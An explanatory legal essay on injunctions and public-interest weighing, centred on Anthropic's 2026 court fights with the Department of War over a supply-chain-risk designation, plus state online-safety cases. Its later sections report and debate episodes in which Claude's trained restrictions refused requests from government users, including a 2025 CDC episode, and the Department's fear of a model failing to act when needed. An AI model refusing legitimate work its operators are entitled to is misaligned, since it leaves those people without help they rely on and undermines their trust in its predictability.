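A judge who finds that blocking a policy would serve the public may still be able to block it only for the plaintiffs. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Three federal judges had blocked it for everyone. Without deciding whether the order was lawful, six justices limited those rulings to what the plaintiffs needed. Justice Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 allows only the kinds of injunction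 that courts traditionally issued, which protected the parties. She wrote that complete relief is "not synonymous" with universal relief, as Lawfare reports. If an injunction guarantees citizenship to a pregnant plaintiff's child, extending it to other people's children would give her nothing more.

Outsiders still benefit when a judge cannot help the plaintiff without also helping them. Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The judge can only order the neighbour to turn it down, which helps everyone else on the street too. Some harms from AI work the same way. A company cannot release a hacking tool to the world while protecting one resident's water supply, so an order for that resident would protect the whole city. But an order for one rejected farmer would only need to cover that farmer's file.

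Limiting whom an order can cover affects the weighing as well as the result. If the order can cover only one farmer, it won't help the other 4,999 whom the software wrongly rejected, so their losses give the judge no reason to issue it. A narrow order also burdens the agency less, which makes it easier to win. Moore describes a California judge who treated the public interest as neutral because the injunction was so limited.

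A class action avoids the problem. The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025) lists it as one of two remaining routes to nationwide relief, along with cases in which the named plaintiff needs a nationwide order to get complete relief. Within two weeks of the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge in New Hampshire had provisionally approved a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. Lawyers can use a class action when they can define a group and show that its members share a legal problem, which is easier for babies born after a certain date than for people whom software has misjudged for many different reasons.

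### Harms that need little proof

Plaintiffs normally have to prove irreparable harm, but judges accept some kinds almost automatically, including the loss of free speech for even a short time. Lichtman, in *Irreparable Benefits* (2007), calls the usual explanation, that money cannot make up for lost speech, "ridiculous", because an activist who missed a demonstration one Sunday might gladly accept enough money to hold ten more the next week. He argues that the real difficulty is that judges cannot work out how much to award.

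Money the plaintiff can never get back also counts. Damages could ordinarily repay the cost of obeying a rule, but governments are largely immune from such claims, so a company that obeys a rule and later proves it unlawful usually bears the cost itself. Many judges therefore treat that cost as irreparable.

Governments also have a shortcut for showing irreparable harm. In 2012 Chief Justice Roberts, acting alone on an emergency request from Maryland, wrote that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court prevents it from enforcing a statute. Federal agencies have made a similar argument. When propane suppliers asked a judge in 2008 to block a federal safety regulation for chemical facilities, the judge held that stopping an agency from enforcing such rules inherently harms it. In disputes over state AI laws, the state can cite its blocked statute as harm, while companies can cite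 lost speech and unrecoverable costs.

The *eBay* ruling took a similar shortcut away from patent holders, whose harm courts used to presume irreparable. Lichtman reports that judges have since become more willing to ask whether money would be an adequate remedy. Environmental plaintiffs have kept part of their shortcut. The Supreme Court said in 1987 that money can seldom repair environmental damage, so a plaintiff who shows that such damage is likely will usually win the comparison of harms. But after *Monsanto* she cannot rely on the breach of the statute alone. She still has to prove that the damage is likely, which is the hard part when the harm is a small increase in many people's risk of dying.

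In January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended a federal workplace safety rule that required large employers to make their workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. States and businesses said the rule would cost them billions of dollars they could not recover, while the government said it would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority thought the rule was probably illegal and said that weighing such tradeoffs was the responsibility of elected officials, so the lives the government expected to save did not affect the result.

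Brooks (2023) argues that this reasoning should extend to cases where judges are unsure whether a rule is legal. If a judge would have to ignore the public interest after a full hearing, Brooks thinks, she should also ignore it at the start, because otherwise the law would depend on when she ruled. Courts may already be moving this way. According to Bray, in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, the four factors are increasingly being reduced to the question of who is likely to win. Bray regrets the change and would use preliminary injunctions mainly to preserve the court's ability to grant a useful remedy later. The weakness in Brooks's argument is that a judge who rules early will sometimes get the law wrong, and the damage from her mistake includes the harm to everyone it affects.

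### A formula for mistakes

An appeals judge in Chicago, Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, built the whole decision around the cost of such mistakes. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had tried to end its contract with a much larger distributor, and the trial judge had ordered it to carry on until the case was over. Posner upheld the order. A judge, he wrote, should grant a preliminary injunction only if

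*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if she grants it. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting.

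Posner added that harm to outsiders belongs in the formula too, on whichever side it falls. Suppose a software company asks a judge to suspend a new safety rule. It has a 60% chance of winning, obeying the rule in the meantime would cost it $50 million that it could never recover, and a suspension would cost the agency $20 million. The expected cost of refusing is 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million, and the expected cost of granting is 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million, so the judge should grant the suspension. If a wrongful suspension would also do $100 million of harm to the people the rule protects, the expected cost of granting rises to 0.4 × $120 million = $48 million, and the judge should refuse. Counting the harm to outsiders raises the chance of winning that the company needs from 29% to 71%.

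Harm to outsiders can also support an order. If the same company, with the same figures, asked a judge to stop a rival's product that would do $100 million of harm to the public while the case was pending, the left side would be 0.6 × 150 = 90, against 8 on the right. The company would deserve its order even with a 12% chance of winning.

The formula discounts harm to the people whom the rule protects by the chance that the rule is lawful, although a suspension would hurt them either way. The justification is that nobody is entitled to the benefits of an unlawful rule. Roberts did not reason this way in *Winter*. He held that the Navy's need for training would outweigh the plaintiffs' interests even if the Navy had broken the law. In Posner's formula, the right side shrinks to nothing as the plaintiff's case approaches certainty, so such a plaintiff would normally win. (Posner did allow that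 limits on the final remedy could affect the weighing.)

Lichtman would add what each side wrongly gains. If *B*<sub>d</sub> is the irreversible benefit to the defendant when a judge wrongly refuses an order, and *B*<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's benefit when she wrongly grants one, she should grant it when

*P* × (*H*<sub>p</sub> + *B*<sub>d</sub>) > (1 − *P*) × (*H*<sub>d</sub> + *B*<sub>p</sub>).

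Counting a company's wrongful profits would matter a great deal when the company harms many people slightly. Suppose the few victims who sue would lose $5 million without an order, an order would cost the company $20 million, and the victims have a 60% chance of winning. Posner's formula compares the victims' loss multiplied by their chance of winning (0.6 × 5 = $3 million) with the company's loss multiplied by its chance of winning (0.4 × 20 = $8 million), so the judge should refuse the order. If the company would also keep $30 million in wrongful profits that no court could later take from it, the victims' side rises to 0.6 × 35 = $21 million. The judge should then grant the order, assuming the victims would gain nothing improper from it. The victims would need evidence about the company's profits, which is often easier to find than evidence about thousands of strangers.

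Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented from Posner's ruling, thought that nobody could put numbers into the formula, and observed that Posner had not tried. He asked why the court should adopt the formula if it added nothing to the old test. Posner agreed that judges usually cannot quantify the factors, and offered the formula only as an aid to thinking. The Seventh Circuit soon reaffirmed the traditional test, as Judge Hubert Will noted with approval in that court's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*.

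Swygert was right about precision, but the lack of numbers puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage, because a company can swear to its own costs while somebody has to estimate the harm to outsiders. Hospital Products argued that the order would leave hospitals with fewer makers of staplers to choose from. Posner accepted that harm to hospitals would count, but he rejected the argument because the company had not shown that staplers were a separate market in which makers could raise prices. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction also normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order proves to be a mistake. In that case the bond was $5 million, and none of it would have gone to the hospitals.

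Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the parties choose to tell the judge. Moore found that in a 2018 Supreme Court dispute over an injunction against Maryland's congressional map, the challengers' brief never mentioned the public interest and the state's mentioned it only in passing.

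## Anthropic v. Department of War and deference on national security

Judges depend most heavily on one side's account in national security cases, because officials hold most of the evidence and claim the expertise to interpret it. In 2026 two federal courts had to decide how far to trust the government's account in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, which bars the supplier from government work. A judge in California ruled the designation illegal. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute.

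### How far judges trust officials

Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington State because the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and a drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance depends on a prediction about what someone might do, and that outsiders lack the expertise to check it. He added that courts are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". That exception matters for Anthropic because Congress has authorized judges to review the kind of decision the Department made.

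In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to officials even though free speech was at stake. American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes peacefully. Chief Justice Roberts accepted the government's view that even this help could free up resources for violence, writing that such conclusions must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". The Court ruled against the activists, although Roberts also wrote that national security does not excuse judges from doing their job.

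In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), five justices upheld a presidential order restricting entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Although Donald Trump had called for a complete ban on Muslims entering the country as a candidate, the justices upheld the order because a security purpose could reasonably explain it. They relied partly on a worldwide review that several agencies had carried out before the order.

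The main limit on deference comes from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question from his first weeks in office and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. Chief Justice Roberts found that the evidence could have supported the decision, but sent it back to the department because the stated reason was "contrived". The census is not a national security matter, so the ruling leaves open how hard a judge should look for pretext when an official cites a threat.

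A judge who asks whether an official's reason is good enough is usually reviewing a prediction about a subject the official knows better than she does. Asking whether the reason is the real one means judging honesty, which courts do every day. Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that Anthropic's case shows why courts must tell genuine national security judgments from pretextual ones. But the same evidence often bears on both questions, since a very weak reason suggests that the official may have had a different one.

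### Two limits in a contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits did not seem to trouble the Department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

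That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

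On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but told them to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

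The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began cutting off access.

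The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael wrote that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during fighting. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here."

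### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two places on 9 March. Section 3252 grew out of congressional concern in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes are similar but define supply chain risk in different words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
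|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
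| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Neither statute has much case law. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reports that the label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went well beyond either statute. Section 3252 covers certain sensitive systems, and Lin found nothing in it that lets a Secretary order every defence contractor to drop a company. By the July hearing, the government's lawyer said this part of the ban was no longer in the case.

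### A stay refused on one company's finances

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction. She began the order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by saying that the case "touches on an important public debate" over whether Claude is ready for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Lin's final judgment replaced the injunction in August.

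Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an unsigned order of 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. They applied the four factors from *Nken*, merging the last two. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but decided on the balance of harms, without assessing Anthropic's chance of winning.

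The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost contracts from the government. But they treated nearly all of its interests as financial. They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that it had not shown that the designation had discouraged it from speaking during the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that Anthropic had put the possible cancellations at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges doubted the size of the losses. Amodei had said that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected, and the publicity had helped make Claude the second most popular app in Apple's store.

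The judges weighed this against the burden on the military of staying with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" while American forces were fighting Iran. They noted that Anthropic supplied updates to Claude with built-in safeguards, that it had recently disagreed with the Department about permitted uses, and that relations had broken down. As evidence of the breakdown, they said Amodei had publicly called the Department's statements "just straight up lies". Lin later found that the phrase came from a memo Amodei wrote to his staff, which a news site published. The D.C. Circuit judges concluded that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than having judges manage how the Department obtained AI in wartime, and cited *Trump v. Hawaii* for their reluctance to override the Department's judgment.

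The April order denying a stay was defensible given that the judges had only a few weeks of briefing, but they probably overstated the burden a stay would have placed on the Department. The Department had given itself 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so it already planned to keep using it until about the start of September. The final ruling came on 25 September, so a stay would have extended that use by less than four weeks, though the judges could not have known this in April. Lin also pointed out that the Department is free to choose its suppliers. Even with the designation suspended, it might have been able to end its contracts in the ordinary way, and the stay would then have mainly affected other companies that used Claude in work for the military.

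Leaving out Anthropic's chance of winning also matters. Under Posner's formula, if the harm to the military were ten times the harm to Anthropic, the company would need a better than 91% chance of winning, and judges could safely skip the question in a case they found difficult. If the two harms were about equal, the result would depend entirely on the chance of winning. The judges seem to have thought the harm to the military was much greater because they deferred to the Department and largely accepted its account of its own needs. They were less sure about a technical point on which that account depended, and ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models after delivering them.

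### Lin's judgment for Anthropic

Lin answered in August that it cannot. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems. A deployed model does not change on its own. Updating it requires training a new model, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. According to Lin, the government had given up most of its argument about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's criticism in the press.

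Lin could reject the claim that Anthropic was a threat without second-guessing a military prediction, because officials' own words and actions contradicted it. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Department just before calling the company a threat. Michael had kept negotiating after describing it as hostile. From April, several agencies worked with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, including on securing critical software. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing it was owed and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. National security, she wrote, "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She rejected only a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against particular agencies.

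In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the justices could weigh a months-long review against a candidate's speeches. Lin had a four-page memo written three days after the President's order, along with social media posts in which two of the responsible officials explained their actions. Her reasoning is closer to *Department of Commerce*, where the record also gave the judges little reason to believe the official account.

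### The D.C. Circuit's answer a month later

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao doubted at the May argument whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Whitford (2026) reported that Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach". The judges split the same way on 25 September, when Katsas wrote for himself and Rao in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 Act covers.

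He relied on the fact, which Anthropic does not dispute, that it builds restrictions into Claude through training. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In Clearinghouse's summary, Katsas treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Henderson's dissent concerned whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

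Lin and Katsas described some of the same events very differently. Lin discussed a 2025 episode in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In her account, the disagreement over the military operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts make sabotage look far-fetched, but they matter less if the question is whether software might fail to do what a soldier asks, since a refusal can do the same damage whatever the motive.

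The two courts also disagreed about why the Department had acted. In a retaliation case, the plaintiff must show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, but the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Katsas held that the Department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. The best evidence for his view is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February. By then Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI and given an interview to the *New York Times*, yet Hegseth offered to drop the matter if the company signed.

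The ultimatum is weaker evidence about the size of the punishment. If the problem was a contract term, the Department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. It is hard to see how banning sales to the entire federal government, or to a defence contractor's accounting department, made the military safer. But only Lin was reviewing those measures. Katsas was reviewing an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which a refused contract term explains much better. On paper, then, both rulings can stand. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the Department's argument that the designations are distinct actions under different statutes, so Lin's ruling does not help Anthropic in Washington.

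On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Katsas had found it enough that the Department gave prompt notice and heard the company's objections afterwards. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. This criticism draws on a familiar argument. When a list of specific acts, such as sabotage and data theft, ends with a general phrase, judges often read the phrase as covering only acts of the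 same kind.

The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The case for leaving it to the Department

The Department's best argument is that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk to operations whatever its intentions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, made this argument in the only brief supporting the government in Washington. It added that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point after the April order. Fox News' *US military confirms use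 of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes his statement that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department.

This argument applies Scalia's view of standing to a contract. If mass surveillance or autonomous weapons threaten the public, voters can elect people who will restrict them, and Congress can pass a law that binds every agency and supplier. Amodei holds no office, so voters cannot remove him. Someone who supports his two limits might object to another supplier's. The maker of the Army's mapping software, for example, might disapprove of an ally and forbid the use of its maps in that ally's defence. A commander who relied on twenty suppliers would need to know twenty sets of rules, and might discover during an operation that two of them conflicted.

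Under an "all lawful uses" term, the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war would still bind the Department, and the Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. *Egan* and *Humanitarian Law Project* suggest that judges should not demand proof when officials have to predict what an unpredictable program will do in battle. A mistaken refusal could lead to deaths, which no court could remedy. The statute also supports the Department, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and judges normally assume that a change of wording has a purpose.

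Much of this is persuasive as a reason to stop buying Claude, but less so as a reason for the designation. Any customer can reject a supplier's terms by going elsewhere, and nobody in either case argued that the Department had to buy from Anthropic. The Department replies that other contractors build Claude into products they sell to it, and that an exclusion covers those products while letting its own contract expire does not. That reply is sound, but it supports only an exclusion about as wide as the one Katsas upheld.

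The statutory argument may also be too broad. Nearly every software maker limits what its products will do, and most licences forbid some uses. If a limit that might frustrate a government user counts as manipulating the product, the Secretary could exclude almost any supplier. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might get them excluded. A supplier that wants to avoid exclusion would then have good reason not to tell the Department about a danger in its own product, even though the public would want officials to know about it.

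The accountability argument is strongest when voters can see what they are voting on. Voters could follow this dispute because Amodei and Hegseth conducted much of it in public, but they are unlikely to see how the Department uses Claude on classified systems. Under *Richardson* and *Clapper*, most people already cannot use the courts to find out.

### Where the exposed public came in

Anthropic's two limits were meant to protect Americans whose records the government might search and people whom an autonomous weapon might kill. In the April order, the judges mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons as the cause of the dispute. In weighing the harms, they counted Anthropic's refusal as a harm to the Department because it barred uses that the Department had recently called essential. The order does not discuss what those uses might do to anyone, and it treats the public interest only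 as an interest in military readiness.

Lin took harm to the public into account by finding, in August, that the government's actions had discouraged people from speaking. This harms listeners as well as speakers, because people who build AI systems are among the few who know what the systems cannot safely do, and Congress can hardly regulate dangers that people are afraid to describe. She also considered the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the value of speech on public matters against the government's need to manage its employees and contractors. She held that the test did not apply and that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

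The ruling only indirectly protects people who might be watched or shot at. Lin set out Amodei's reasons for the two limits, but she did not need to decide whether he was right, because the First Amendment protects mistaken criticism too. She could have reached the same result if Anthropic's objection had been unrelated to public safety. The claims she upheld were about speech, fair procedure and the limits of a statute, and all of them belonged to the company.

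The government, by contrast, did raise the safety of third parties. At the July hearing, its lawyer argued that guardrails the Department did not know about could endanger civilians as well as soldiers, according to Lawfare. A program that refuses to identify a school next to a target could get children killed. Anthropic feared the same kind of harm to the same kind of people from autonomous weapons, but only the harm the government described supported a party's legal position.

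Those people had almost no way to bring their own claims to court. Americans who suspect they are being surveilled face the problems of proof in *Clapper*. People abroad have even less chance of a hearing. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued, but in 2010 the full D.C. Circuit held that judges cannot decide whether such a strike was justified.

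Fifteen groups of amici supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers, employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, investors, and free speech organisations from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the libertarian Cato Institute. Most had relevant expertise or their own interest in the result. The ACLU and CDT came closest to representing people under surveillance, with a brief on what AI can do with bulk data. In April the judges accepted the briefs that had arrived by then, including that one, but wrote nothing about the people it described. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that in October Panetta, former security officials and the theologians supported a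 rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching.

A careful judge might still have given those people little weight in April, because a stay would have done little for them. The Department could buy from a company that accepted its clause, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used the model, so the Department could have broken either promise without the company knowing.

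The same finding weakens the Department's case. A supplier that cannot see or stop what its customer does is badly placed to interfere with a battle. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but when he explained this to Lin, he pointed to a meeting in which the company said officials could call to ask for an exception. If an officer had ignored the limits and never called, Claude would have worked just as before, unless its training made it refuse.

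Katsas relied on that exception, and the facts about it support both sides. If Claude's training would make it refuse to help watch a whole population, the refusal would protect people much better than a contract clause, but it would also be the kind of unpredictable failure that the Department says it cannot accept. If the training would not make it refuse, both the risk to operations and the protection are small. Neither court had evidence about whether Claude would refuse to help with mass surveillance in particular. That evidence would not have been difficult to collect, since the Department tests each model before using it and could have asked it to help with such surveillance.

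The contract would still have had some value. Officials who sign a promise usually have lawyers who remind them of it, and an employee who saw a breach could have reported a violation of a clear rule. But a company can sue over a broken promise only if it learns of the breach, and American courts generally do not let members of the public enforce a government contract just because they benefit from it. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, which might reveal its use to search Americans' records, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. To catch a breach, it would have had to ask for them or for an independent inspector, which would have given the Department a much better argument that its supplier wanted a place in the chain of command.

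## Company challenges to laws that protect the public

In the Anthropic cases, nobody before the judges represented the people whose records the military might search. A state legislature can change that by passing a law to protect them, which the state's attorney general then has to defend when a company sues. Companies can easily start such suits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California disclosure law before it took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI had standing because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. The lawyers in *Clapper* also feared a future harm, but xAI could point to a published statute that imposed requirements on it.

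### What the state has to prove

Most of these suits rely on the First Amendment, which protects companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. Companies often also argue that the law burdens interstate trade or that federal law overrides it. What the state must show depends heavily on the claim and the test the judge applies.

| Test or claim | When it applies | What the state needs |
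|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law ignores content, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | An important interest, and not much more burden than necessary |
| Relaxed review of disclosures | The law makes a business publish plain facts about its product | A reasonable purpose, such as informing buyers, and no undue burden |
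| Rational basis | The law affects no fundamental right | Any conceivable good reason |
| Interstate commerce | The law treats local and outside firms alike but burdens trade | Local benefits that the burden does not clearly outweigh |
| Federal preemption | A federal law may conflict with the state's | Room left by Congress for state rules |

Under strict scrutiny, a state may have to prove that the harm it wants to prevent is real. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies did not show that the games made children aggressive. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court did not require California to identify a particular child harmed by a game, because evidence about children in general would have been enough.

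A claim that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce seems to call most directly for weighing public benefit against business cost, but judges are reluctant to do so. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to compare a farmer's costs with a voter's moral objection. An AI developer that trains one model for the whole country would get the same answer if it objected that one state's rules affected its work everywhere.

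Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law however many people the state law protects, so evidence of harm cannot save the state law. Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so the federal government has instead challenged state AI laws in court. A December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force must base its challenges on the Constitution or an existing federal law.

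### Age checks in Texas

The most important recent victory for a protective law is *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law. The law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Violators face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in. A pornography industry trade association, several companies and a performer sued, arguing that the checks burden adults, who have a right to see most of this material.

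The three courts applied different tests. The trial judge used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The Fifth Circuit required only a rational basis and lifted the order. Justice Thomas, writing for six Supreme Court justices, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep this material from children and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, which makes the burden on adults incidental. The law easily passed intermediate scrutiny. Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well, and it could leave out search engines and most social media because a state may address one part of a problem at a time.

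Thomas wrote little in the opinion about the evidence of harm. He reported the sponsors' view that pornography is "addictive", affects developing brains and leads to risky sexual behaviour, but did not examine it. He relied on earlier rulings for the importance of protecting children. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two others, agreed about the harm, writing that "No one doubts" the material can do great harm to children. She would have made Texas show that nothing less burdensome to adults would work, and thought it might well have succeeded. All nine justices therefore accepted a harm to millions of children without asking for proof about any particular child, which is far more than the Court has done for private plaintiffs with dispersed injuries.

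Other online safety laws may not get the same treatment. The Harvard Law Review comment *Constitutional Law Leading Case* argues that the ruling has limited impact because only sexual material is protected for adults but not for minors.

### Children on social media

Ordinary posts are protected speech even for teenagers, yet in 2026 states won several appeals against NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. In June the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. The majority began by describing what social media does to children. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, calls these passages "cherry-picked" horror stories and says the judges ignored evidence that complicates the picture. He firmly opposes such laws, but his complaint has some force because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, whereas everyone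 in *Paxton* agreed that Texas had good reason to keep pornography from children. NetChoice called the ruling "egregiously wrong" and asked for a rehearing in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026).

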